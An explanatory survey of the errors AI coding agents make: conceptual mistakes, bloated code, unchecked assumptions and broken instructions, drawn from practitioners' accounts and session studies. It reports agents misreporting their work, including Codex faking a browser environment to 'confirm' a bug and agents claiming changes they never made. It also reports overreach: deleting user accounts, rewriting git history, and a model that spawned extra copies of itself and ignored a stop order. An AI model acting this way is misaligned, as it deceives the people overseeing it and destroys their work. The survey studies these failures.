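# Recurring errors of AI coding models: conceptual mistakes, needless complexity and unrecognised confusion

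## What do programmers say coding models get wrong?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself. It reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a task that a person described in ordinary language. Two popular examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Programmers have written a great deal about the mistakes these agents make. Since the end of 2025, their complaints have shifted towards code that runs but is based on a wrong idea, is several times longer than it needs to be, or depends on a guess the agent never mentioned.

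### How a coding agent works

The language model at the centre of a coding agent only continues a piece of text. In an example from the programmer Simon Willison's *How coding agents work*, a model given "the cat sat on the" will almost certainly produce "mat". An ordinary program around the model, which programmers call the scaffold or harness, does the rest. It gives the model the user's request and descriptions of tools for searching the project, opening a file, replacing lines or running a command. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and has the model continue. Willison summarises this in *What is agentic engineering?* as "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

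Suppose an online shop rejects customers whose names contain accents, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent searches for the code that checks names, opens a few files, changes a line and runs the project's tests. A test is a small program that runs one part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. If a test fails, the error message goes back into the text and the agent tries again. Many models also write out a chain of reasoning as they go, explaining what to do next and why. The full record of the run, including every command, every result and all the reasoning, is called its trajectory. The finished change often becomes a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that a colleague can read, or "review", before it is added to the project.

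Agents don't carry lessons from one session to the next unless someone arranges it, so users keep instructions in a file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, for the agent to read. Claude Code and similar tools also have a plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan before it edits anything.

The leading models at the end of 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Vibe Check* (Parrott and Shipper, 2026) describes the slightly older Fable 5.1 running for days at a time on coding problems that Fable 5 could not solve. Mowshowitz (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026) uses Opus 5.5 for most things and keeps Fable 5.2 for unusually hard, long or complex work.

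### Karpathy's list

The best-known account of what coding agents get wrong is a note posted on X in January 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who once led AI at Tesla. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he had told an interviewer in October 2025 that agents "just don't work". In November he still did about 80% of his coding by hand. By December agents did 80% of it, which he called the biggest change to his programming in roughly two decades. His post is mostly enthusiastic, which is one reason other programmers took its complaints seriously. The blogger atmoio reproduces them at length in *There is no skill in AI coding*.

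Karpathy said the mistakes had become subtle and conceptual, like those a hasty junior developer makes. A conceptual error is code that runs but is based on a wrong idea of what the existing code does, what the task needs or what a change will achieve. In the shop example, an agent might strip the accents from every name before checking it. The check and the tests then pass, but José's parcels arrive addressed to Jose, and the new customer records no longer match the bank's.

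He thought the models' most common problem was making wrong assumptions on the user's behalf and then building on them without verifying them. Here the agent assumed that nobody needs the accents after the check. It could have found out whether that was true by reading the code that prints the labels or by asking the owner.

Karpathy also described a group of failures around confusion, which here refers to moments when the request is unclear or contradicts the code, and a careful person would stop. He wrote that the models "don't manage their confusion" and that they don't ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies, lay out the tradeoffs between different approaches, or push back on bad instructions. He still found them a little too sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. He said plan mode helped, but he wanted something lighter that would work in the middle of a task.

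Another complaint is that the models write too much code. Karpathy complained that they bloat abstractions and leave behind dead code, which nothing uses any more. An abstraction is a general layer of code that several specific cases can share, so it is wasteful when there is only one case. He described an agent writing a brittle construction of 1,000 lines, then agreeing at once and cutting it to 100 when he asked whether it couldn't just do something simpler. His question implies that a simpler design exists, and such questions often reveal what the design is. The agent's quick fix therefore doesn't show that it could have written the short version unprompted, though it may be that the long version was only a habit.

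His last complaint was that models sometimes changed or deleted comments and code unrelated to the task, apparently because the models did not understand them well enough. He had tried to correct all these habits with a few simple instructions in CLAUDE.md, but they persisted.

Wrong assumptions are harder to catch than excessive length or deleted comments. Anyone who reads the change can see that it is too long, and can see a deleted comment if they look for it. But code based on a wrong assumption looks the way it would if the assumption were true, so a reviewer has to know the fact that the agent got wrong to notice the error. For code that matters, Karpathy advised watching agents "like a hawk".

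### The errors of earlier tools

Earlier models made errors that were easier to notice. In October 2025, Willison (2025) passed on a complaint about colleagues who submitted AI-written code they had barely skimmed. Reviewers were finding libraries that did not exist, new functions that nothing called, and obvious compilation errors, which prevent code from being turned into a working program. The coding-tool company Kilo writes in *SOTA Models Should Learn to KISS (Fable 5 Experiment)* that older models invented functions or misunderstood the framework, and a programmer could quickly reject the result, whereas Fable 5's failures are subtler.

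Part of the explanation is that coding tools now run the code they write. Dan Luu recalls in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that language models did not do this in August 2024, when a useful trick was to write a small loop that compiled the code, ran the tests and prompted the model again until everything passed. AI companies have since built that loop into their tools. If a model calls a function that doesn't exist, the agent now gets an error message within seconds and fixes the call before the user sees it. The errors that still reach the user are the ones that running the code does not expose, and Karpathy's list consists mostly of these.

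The models improved as well. *Link* (2026), a blogger's summary of a talk by Willison, reports that he dated the point at which agents could do real work to November 2025. Karpathy put a similar threshold in December. But functions that nothing calls, one of the faults in the October complaint, still appear as dead code in Karpathy's note three months later.

### What other programmers report

In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, the software engineer Addy Osmani started from Karpathy's note and described how the errors unfold over time. A model misunderstands something early and builds a whole feature on it, and nobody notices until five pull requests later, when the design is already fixed. Osmani has seen code on his own teams that looked right in review and broke three commits later, when somebody changed a neighbouring system. In another case, Claude wrote a feature he had been putting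 off. The tests passed, and he skimmed the code and merged it, but three days later he could not explain how it worked. His categories are largely Karpathy's with new names, so they hardly count as independent confirmation, though the incidents are his own.

Mario Zechner complains that coding agents' small errors accumulate. He created Pi, the agent framework behind the popular OpenClaw project, and Willison (2026) says this gives his opinions "considerable credibility". In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Zechner (2026) grants that most agent errors are harmless individually, such as a useless method, a data type that makes no sense or some duplicated code, and that people make them too. But a person can write only so much bad code in a day, and usually cleans it up when working with it becomes painful. Agents have no such limit, and they repeat the same error until someone notices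 and writes a rule against it.

Zechner also suggests why agents duplicate code. An agent sees only the parts of a project that its searches find. As the project grows, those searches miss more of the relevant code, so the agent rewrites code that already exists, which makes the project larger still. He estimates that two people using agents can make a codebase as tangled in weeks as a big company would in years. He calls his evidence anecdotal, and some of it is hearsay about companies. His explanation is easier to believe than his timescale. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* gives a small example of such duplication, a private web application with half a dozen functions that do nearly the same job. Each function made sense by itself, but their structures differed slightly because the model had written the same logic afresh each time.

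*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* gives the most detailed account. A researcher at New York University spent two weeks, at 15 hours a day or more, building a Python program with agents, mostly Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5. The program analyses code in a special-purpose language, and it had to tell whether a given word was a variable, a theorem or a definition. The reliable way to do this is to work out the structure of the code around the word. The agent used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and when these fell short it added rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. When asked to find the root cause of a bug, it often found it, but then said that a proper fix would be a lot of work and patched the symptom. When told to remove all the regular expressions, it left some in and reported that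 they were gone.

The researcher calls this "close the issue" mode, in which the agent writes the smallest patch that satisfies the current tests. Changing too little can lead to the excess code Karpathy complained about, because an agent that never revisits a design has to add a special case for each new problem. The researcher ended up with 2,000 lines of Python that mostly duplicated other code. The overall verdict was still favourable. The work would have taken about a month without agents, and the agent implemented a better design well once the researcher supplied the idea.

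Luu's worst story is from 2025, when he asked Codex to find which change had introduced a bug. Codex gave several answers that could not be right, then named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When he tried the same thing by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. He adds, apparently in earnest, that the experience made him want to use agents more.

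### Models released in the second half of 2026

Newer models do not always improve on these habits. In August 2026 the pseudonymous developer Mun logadan wrote in *Why does Opus 5 feel worse to work with?* that Claude Opus 5 was more capable than Opus 4.7 and 4.8 but a worse colleague. He said the older models stopped to ask when his intent was unclear, while Opus 5 made assumptions without checking and reinterpreted his plans without asking. Unchecked assumptions had been Karpathy's main complaint seven months earlier, and Mun logadan thought the older Opus models had largely stopped making them.

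Parrott and Shipper tested Fable 5.1 for about a week before its release in September and called it the strongest coding model they had used, but it also overdid things. In their non-coding tests, they asked for eight to twelve quotations and got 43, and five out of 27 were not in the source. At the highest effort setting, it started extra copies of itself that the job didn't need, and it kept working when Shipper told it to stop and explain. They praised the same tendency when a colleague had it build a document editor from scratch and it added useful details he had not requested.

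Karpathy complained in January that models meddled with neighbouring code and never asked questions. Some current complaints are the opposite. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, lists habits that users may encounter with the company's best public model, such as reporting nearby problems without fixing them, asking for approvals it doesn't need, or ending a turn before the work is done. The guide also lists a more familiar problem, that a coding agent may repeat existing code instead of merging it. Model makers can apparently shift such habits in either direction, but seem to find it hard to strike a balance.

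Other users find little to complain about. In *Fable 5.1* (September 2026), a developer could not easily say what kind of work Fable 5 had been unable to complete, so he found it hard to imagine what a better model would add. He still does not think software engineering is solved, and gives the example of Anthropic's own app, which kept showing him a full-screen box inviting him to try a model he was already using. Luu runs a system that turns customers' support tickets into proposed bug fixes. People review every fix, and at the time of writing they knew of no case in which the bug was not real. He also finds that some failures that were common a year earlier have become much rarer. But when he asked successive models, from GPT-5.1 to Fable, to design a program that plays a board game, they failed in the same ways, often with the same bad ideas. Fable could at least continue by itself after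 15 or 20 corrections.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

These are experienced people describing what they saw, and they are good at noticing kinds of error. For example, Zechner's essay, the New York diary and Anthropic's guide to a model released about a year after the one in the diary all mention duplicated code, so the problem is probably real.

These reports are much less useful for comparing models. When GPT-5.5 came out, Luu read that some users found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 because it made fewer mistakes, while others found it more expensive because it went off track and overthought. He ran three small benchmarks and found support for both opinions, depending on the task. Chance also contributes to the disagreement. On one benchmark, where the agent has to speed up a piece of code, the speedup from GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting had a standard deviation of 0.075 between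 runs, which is larger than the 0.069 difference between the average results of the best and worst GPT configurations he tested. Someone who tries each model once or twice could therefore conclude that either is better, and Luu compares such beliefs to gamblers' faith in lucky socks.

Programmers' experience also depends on how many agents they run. Luu estimates that each of his agents breaks a given clear written rule about once every hundred days. At that rate, someone with ten agents and ten rules would see about one breach a day, which a reviewer would probably catch. Someone with a thousand agents and the same rules would see about a hundred a day. The two could disagree about whether the rules work even if both reported their experience accurately.

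Several of these programmers also have ties to Anthropic. Karpathy joined the company four months after his note, according to Axios's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). By September Osmani was writing for Anthropic's developer site, where his guide *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code* (2026) says that the new model states plainly what it did. Such ties are a reason to discount praise more than criticism. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, was speaking against his employer's interest when he warned, in a remark Willison (2026) quoted in September, that without many automatic checks Claude's code can become a mess that is hard to maintain.

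In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Cal Newport surveyed a wider sample of more than 300 developers in the winter of 2025–26. Most described a large shift in how they work, which is little evidence of how often the code was wrong. Individual accounts don't give a rate either, because people tend to write about the session in which an agent faked a video and not the many in which it fixed the bug. Luu comes closest to giving one. He says "maybe 50%" of agents' explanations were completely wrong when he asked them to explain when a bug had appeared, though this is a rough guess about one kind of request.

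## How common is each kind of error in real use?

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for ordinary work on 1,639 projects. It identifies errors by looking for times when a developer objected to what the agent had done. The most common objection was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. This method misses errors that nobody mentioned, which probably include many of the subtle conceptual errors that Karpathy described.

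### How the episodes were counted

Tang and colleagues found 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with the tool SpecStory and posted alongside their code on the code-sharing site GitHub between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 sessions came from an early release of a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues introduced in *SWE-chat* (2026). The developers in that collection had agreed to have their sessions logged. About 60% of all the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, where the agent works in a panel beside the code. The rest, mostly with Claude Code, took place on the command line, where the user types requests into a text window. These developers are early adopters working in public, and agents may perform differently on a company's private code.

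The researchers count an episode only if the developer's messages contain a correction or complaint, which they call pushback. In one session, a developer asked "could we paginate?", meaning split a long list into pages. The agent made the list load more items as the user scrolled, and called this pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, which the researchers counted as pushback. If the developer had rewritten the code without comment, they would not have counted the episode.

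The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each session in full, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. It produced 29,896 candidate records, each with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model compared every record with its quotations and rejected nearly half, leaving 16,118. The most common reason for rejection was that the record listed work as skipped when the agent might have done it outside the visible chat.

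The method seems good at finding pushback. Two experts checked 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% genuine. They also read 30 complete sessions and rated the search's completeness at an average of 1.77 out of 2. When the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the process on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4.

### Seven kinds of error

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes by what the agent had done wrong.

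| Kind of error | What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | Went against something the developer had explicitly said | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Inaccurate self-report | Gave a false account of its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty implementation | Attempted the right thing but wrote incorrect code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
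| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the cause of a problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Operational error | Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The shares add up to about 130% because an episode can belong to more than one kind. About 70% of episodes have one label and nearly all the others have two. One episode was both a misreading and an overreach. A developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, although the developer wanted landscape throughout.

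These percentages are shares of complaints, so 38.3% does not mean that agents break 38% of their instructions. There were about 78 episodes per 100 sessions, and they came in clusters. After a session with an episode, the next session on the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one.

Broken constraints range from minor to destructive. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Another agent repeatedly changed a login system's settings in ways that would delete its user accounts, and the developer said the agent had already destroyed earlier users' data. In 74% of these episodes, the recorded cause is that the agent failed to follow a clear instruction, which does little to explain why the agent broke the constraint.

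About 44% of the episodes of misread intent happened because the request left a gap that the agent filled wrongly, and 41% of the wrong diagnoses happened because the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project. One agent insisted that the files named in an error message did not exist, and blamed the error on outdated settings at the hosting service, until the developer ran the build again and got the same errors. These percentages are rough, because GPT-5.4's labels for causes matched the experts' in only 72% of the records they checked, and it could not identify a cause for 27% of all episodes.

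### What the errors cost

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust on the developer's part. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a program that no longer built. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. These figures cover only harm visible in the conversation, so a session that seems to have gone well may have introduced a bug that reaches customers a month later.

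Only 9.3% of episodes have a visible ending, probably because people seldom write back to confirm that something now works. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The last figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their own errors, because mistakes they fix before anyone complains usually aren't counted as episodes.

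### Editors, the command line and the trend over time

Developers complained less often on the command line, with about 0.05 episodes per message compared with 0.13 in editors. But half of the command-line episodes involved a broken constraint, and damage there reached outside systems more often, in 7.8% of damaging episodes compared with 1.6% in editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that people work closely with an agent in an editor and hand over bigger jobs on the command line. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not be the cause. The differences in broken constraints and faulty code persisted, though they were somewhat smaller, when the researchers compared only SpecStory sessions.

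The number of episodes per message fell from February 2025 to April 2026, perhaps partly because of a move to the command line, where complaints are rarer. Faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and overreach made up a shrinking share of the episodes. Broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share, but because episodes became rarer overall, this does not mean that agents made these errors more often.

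The evidence for an increase in broken constraints is fairly strong, because the increase appears separately in editors and on the command line. The evidence for an increase in self-report problems is weaker. Their share rose in both settings, but neither rise was statistically significant on its own, so much of the overall increase could come from the move to the command line, where complaints about self-reports are more common. The data don't cover models released in the second half of 2026.

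### What pushback leaves out

The agent in the earlier example strips the accents from customers' names. The tests pass, the developer thanks it and the session ends, so the study would count no error. When José complains about his parcel weeks later, the developer may open a new session and ask for a fix to the address labels, without objecting to anything the agent has done in that session.

A broken constraint is much easier to notice, because the developer wrote the constraint. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data miss some kinds of error more than others. Developers tend to complain about broken constraints and overreach, but they often fix small coding errors without saying anything. The 38.3% for broken constraints is therefore probably too high as a share of all errors, and the shares that contain conceptual errors are probably too low, though nobody knows by how much.

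In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure silent failures in general chat by having Claude Opus 4.6 judge 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the users' requests to four newer models. Failures fell from about 42% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still silent.

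The 79% figure doesn't necessarily apply to coding. Most of the conversations were a single request and reply, which gave the user little chance to object, and the figure fell to 50% in longer ones. The most common type of silent failure was a conversation that ended abruptly, but satisfied users also leave that way. Software development was also the subject most strongly associated with visible failures. Even at 50%, though, user pushback would miss many failures.

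Baumann and colleagues give another reason to expect silent rejections. By September 2026 their collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, and only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the versions users saved. The collection excludes sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely.

The measured rate of pushback depends as much on how it is defined as on the data. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. This is roughly nine times the rate of episodes per message that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, although the two studies share some sessions. The 46% includes messages in which the user supplies missing information or redirects the approach, which don't necessarily mean that the agent made a mistake. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that had held up the work, and one of their episodes can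 cover several complaints.

Researchers can find false reports without relying on complaints by checking the log, where they can compare what the agent told the user with what its tools returned. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the AI research lab Transluce, used an AI judge to do this and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The inaccurate self-reports in the larger study come to about 18 per 100 sessions. The figures are compatible because the Transluce judge called a case severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and it excused honest mistakes. Conceptual errors are harder to find this way, since the log may contain nothing that contradicts them.

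### Two other ways of finding errors

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, looked for errors that developers had blamed on AI. They searched commit messages, the notes developers attach to saved code changes, for phrases such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and got 914 matches. They kept 230 after removing duplicates, commits that were no longer available and cases without strong evidence that AI had caused the problem. They added 453 exchanges from 299 ChatGPT conversations in which the model had apologised, and 185 passages from interviews with 20 developers and researchers.

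From these they built a list of 87 types of problem. Code that did the wrong thing accounted for 38.8% of the cases, code that would not build or had similar basic faults for about 25%, and code that was hard to read or maintain for 11.8%. The 25% figure is probably out of date, because the commits run from 2022 to October 2025 and the conversations are with a chatbot rather than with agents that run their own code.

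The researchers found 54 errors in the conversations where code was built on the wrong approach, but only seven in the commits. In one conversation, ChatGPT had to restore marks showing which syllable of a word is stressed. It treated the marks as punctuation, which split the words in two, and then kept adjusting the spacing instead of changing its approach. The researchers suggest that developers rarely commit code whose logic is visibly wrong. Another possible reason for the gap is that nobody writes a commit blaming the AI when the logic is wrong but looks right. In the interviews, 19 of the 20 participants described subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code.

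DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, looked for errors by building software itself. Its researchers made more than 15 applications with five tools, including Claude and Cursor, in tests dated November 2025. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns:

- page layout
- keeping track of what the user has done
- business rules
- stored data
- connections to outside services
- security
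- repeated code
- awareness of the rest of the project
- error handling

In one example, a shop was supposed to take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent wrote code that took 10% off each item priced over $40. A customer who buys three $20 items should save $6 but saves nothing, and the program shows no error. In another example, a journal app was supposed to use an outside AI service to summarise the user's entry. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so the request failed and the app displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day. A user who never reads the code could easily miss either fault. DAPLab lists these patterns but does not say how often each one occurred.

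### How the programmers' complaints fit the counts

Karpathy's complaints, which The Decoder also summarised, only partly match the categories that researchers have counted.

| Complaint | Nearest measured category | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual errors | Wrong diagnosis, misread intent and part of faulty implementation | Faulty implementation also includes code that does not compile |
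| Unchecked assumptions | Acting before gathering enough information, a cause of 11.1% of episodes | Leaves out assumptions that the developer never discovered |
| Meddling with unrelated code | Overreach, 10.2% of episodes | Also includes edits made in reply to a question |
| Too much code | Maintainability, 11.8% of cases in the list of 87 types | The study of sessions has no such category |
| Not asking questions, not objecting, agreeing too readily | None | Counted only if the developer complained |

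There is therefore no single figure for conceptual errors. Between 27.0% and 38.5% of episodes involve a wrong diagnosis or a misread request, depending on how much the two categories overlap. That range includes some episodes that involve no code and omits some faulty implementations that should count as conceptual errors.

The study of sessions counts needless code under more than one category. An over-engineered solution can count as misread intent, or as a broken constraint if the developer had asked for something minimal. Only 11.8% of the cases that Tufano and colleagues collected concern maintainability, yet 19 of their 20 interviewees mentioned it. The interviewers asked about the main categories, which raises that number. But developers may also tolerate tangled code that works, and so leave no record of it.

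Questions that an agent should have asked are the hardest to count. The second pass in the study of sessions removed roughly 590 records that criticised how an agent worked, for example for not asking first, because the developer had not complained. Baumann and colleagues report that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, but that figure doesn't show how often it should have.

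Broken constraints are the largest measured category, but Karpathy touched on them in his note only when he wrote that his instructions in CLAUDE.md had failed to fix the other habits.

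## How does code that looks right turn out to be conceptually wrong?

Code can do exactly what it was meant to do and still be wrong if the plan behind it depended on a false belief. Researchers who checked the written reasoning of coding agents found that about one in ten statements about the task was false, and they linked two-thirds of the failed code changes to at least one false statement. In the false statements, the agents usually named the right function or file but were wrong about what it did, and they seldom invented things.

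### Payments matched by email address

Karpathy gave an example in an April 2026 talk to startup founders, transcribed in *Andrej Karpathy* (2026). He had used an agent to build MenuGen, an app that takes a photo of a restaurant menu and shows pictures of the dishes. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent's code matched each purchase to a user by looking for a Google account with the same email address as the Stripe payment, instead of using a permanent ID for each user.

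Suppose Ana signs in with her personal email address but enters her work address at checkout because she wants the receipt there. Stripe charges her card and sends the app a confirmation with the work address. The app finds no account under that address, so Ana doesn't get the credits she paid for. If she had entered a shared office address that a colleague uses to sign in, the colleague would have received her credits.

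An ordinary test would not reveal this. Whoever writes it will probably give the invented customer only one email address, so when the test simulates a payment, the credits reach her account and the test passes. To write a test that fails, the author has to realise that the two addresses can differ, and someone who realised that would not have matched accounts by address. Agents often write their own tests, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new test can cover more behaviour and still rest on the same misreading that produced the faulty code.

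The usual solution is to give each user an ID at sign-up, attach it to the payment and use it to find the account when the confirmation arrives. Karpathy (2026) calls the agent's version "plausible code, but bad system design" in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which a language model wrote at his request and he then read over. The agent did not apply the fact that people have more than one email address, though any current model would almost certainly confirm it if asked.

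### How researchers checked the agents' claims

Code alone may not show what an agent believed, but an agent that writes out its reasoning sometimes states the belief. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such statements in 400 trajectories, which they collected by running four models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real changes to large software projects. The benchmark grades each patch, or code change, with hidden tests, automatic checks that the agent does not see while it works.

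The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, all running in the same simple scaffold. Wang and colleagues chose open-weight models, which anyone can download, because commercial developers usually hide their models' raw reasoning. The results may not carry over to Claude or GPT models.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna split the reasoning into separate claims that someone could check against the task description, the original code or the documentation. They left out plans, open questions and statements about the agent's own edits. The study covers only claims about the task, although agents can also be wrong about their environment, such as whether a test run succeeded. The study sorts these claims into four types, illustrated here with the shop that rejects accented names.

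| What the claim is about | Example from the shop | Share of claims | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing code | "Nothing uses the name after the check" (false) | 43.9% | 13.5% |
| What the existing code lacks | "The check rejects accented letters" (true) | 2.3% | At least 10.2% |
| Requirements | "Customers with accented names must be able to order" (true) | 31.9% | 5.5% |
| How a fix works | "Removing the accents first solves the problem" (false) | 22.0% | 14.7% |

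GPT-5.6 Luna did not see the correct patch or the test results, so it could not use hindsight to pick out claims. It found 76,537 claims, about 191 per run, which together made up 18.5% of the reasoning text. The researchers checked 2,149 of them by hand and judged 93.3% to be real claims labelled with the right type.

A second agent, also based on GPT-5.6 Luna, then checked every claim. It had a fresh copy of the original project, could run code and read documentation, and had to cite its evidence. It found evidence supporting 81.8% of the claims and contradicting 11.2%, and could not settle the rest. The researchers reviewed 896 of the contradicted claims and agreed with the agent on 86.3%. Adjusting for the claims on which they disagreed lowers the error rate to 9.6%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody searched for false claims that the agent had accepted. The percentages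 in the table are unadjusted.

### What the agents got wrong

Agents were much more reliable in their understanding of the task than of the code they were changing. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent can usually read the requirements directly from the task description, which is detailed in SWE-bench Pro. But it has to infer how existing code behaves after reading only part of it, and its claims about a fix are predictions about code it has not written yet.

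Developers' everyday requests are often much shorter than a benchmark's task descriptions, so the 5.5% figure for requirements is probably too low for ordinary work. Tang and colleagues found that misread requests are a common complaint in such work.

The researchers also sorted the errors they had manually confirmed. In 53.3%, the agent described the right thing incorrectly. In another 24.7%, it stated something too generally, and in 10.7% it left out a case that mattered. Only 11.3% referred to a wrong or nonexistent object, such as a misnamed setting. Running the code usually exposes a wrong name, but it doesn't produce an error message when the agent has described a real function incorrectly.

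In one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make the open-source program Flipt reject invalid settings for Redis, a system Flipt can use to store temporary data. The model wrote a function called "validate" to check those settings, and reasoned that Flipt's settings loader would call it because of its name. But the loader only calls such functions for the top-level sections of the settings file, and the Redis settings are nested deeper. The new function therefore never ran, and Flipt kept accepting invalid Redis settings.

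A reviewer who reads the new function will find nothing wrong with it, and a test that calls it directly can pass. The error shows up only if someone loads a complete settings file with a bad Redis value, or reads the loader, which the agent had not changed. In a third of all the confirmed errors, the agent likewise misstated what the existing code does.

By contrast, in two-thirds of the errors about requirements, the agent understood the rule but applied it to too many or too few cases.

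### Older and newer models

The newer model in each family solved many more tasks but also made more false claims.

| Model | Released | Tasks solved, of 100 | Claims judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 43 | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 64 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 44 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 61 | 12.0% |

The newer models wrote more than three and a half times as much reasoning as their predecessors and made about twice as many claims. As a result, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 60% more false claims than its predecessor despite its lower error rate. Qwen3.8 made 130% more than its own predecessor.

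Qwen3.8 makes more than three times as many claims about existing code as Qwen3.6 does, and agents often get those wrong, so its higher error rate does not necessarily mean that it reasons less carefully. Wang and colleagues calculated that if Qwen3.8 had been wrong about each type of claim as often as Qwen3.6, this shift alone would have raised the overall error rate from 9.8% to 11.7%. An agent that investigates more of the code has more chances to be wrong about it, but it may also find what it needs to solve the task.

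### Do false claims cause the failures?

Of the 400 patches, 188 failed the hidden tests. For each failure, a researcher worked out what changes would make the patch pass and meet the requirements, then searched the agent's reasoning for false claims that led to the defects. The researchers found 182 such claims, with at least one in 127 of the 188 runs (67.6%). About 38% of the claims concerned existing code, 34% requirements and 27% how a fix works. The share for requirements is high given that agents seldom get them wrong, possibly because a patch is more likely to depend on a misread requirement than on other errors.

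To test the link, the researchers replayed each run up to the moment before the agent submitted its patch. They then sent the agent a message correcting one false claim and asked it to revise its work. In 89.0% of the replays, the agent fixed the defect linked to that claim. The revisions changed a median of 13 lines, compared with 101 in the original patches.

But correcting one claim resolved the whole task in only 11.5% of cases. Even when the researchers corrected all the linked claims in a run, only 22 of the 127 runs passed. One reason is that most of these patches had other problems. On average, the fixes for the linked claims made up 40.1% of the lines that had to change.

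Some of the other defects were editing slips. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right to move a function from one file to another, but it deleted the function from the first file and never added it to the second. No false claim preceded that mistake, and the researchers found none linked to any defect in 61 of the failed runs.

The other reason is that the tests sometimes did not cover the behaviour that was fixed. In the forum software NodeBB, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It considered whether capital letters should matter and settled on "Probably exact", so its patch blocked ordinary users only if they typed a reserved tag exactly. But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could type "LOCKED" and get the reserved tag "locked". The agent fixed this when the researchers corrected the claim, but the test results did not reflect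 the fix.

The replay is good evidence that the agents could have avoided these defects if they had known the relevant fact, but weaker evidence that their false statements caused the defects. Telling an agent the fact would probably have helped even if it had never written the opposite, and Wang and colleagues did not test this on defects with no false claim behind them. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of what it computes.

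### False claims in successful runs

Of the 212 runs that passed the hidden tests, 205 (96.7%) contained at least one false claim. This is unsurprising when an agent makes nearly 200 claims and gets about a tenth of them wrong. Failed runs had more false claims on average than successful ones (25.2 compared with 17.9), mainly because they had more claims of every kind. The two runs with the most false claims, 128 each, both succeeded.

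Many false claims do no harm because the agent notices the mistake in time. While working on the web browser qutebrowser, Qwen3.8 assumed that a library would treat version 5.4 as equal to version 5.4.0. It corrected the assumption after a check it had written failed. Other false claims do no harm because the patch does not depend on them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash said that all of qutebrowser's workarounds for particular websites used automatically generated names. One existing workaround did not, but the one the agent was adding did, so the mistake did not affect the patch.

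In the failed runs, only about one in 26 false claims led directly to an identifiable defect, so a tool that flagged every false claim would not be much use on its own. A reviewer would still have to work out which claims the patch depends on.

### Plausible patches

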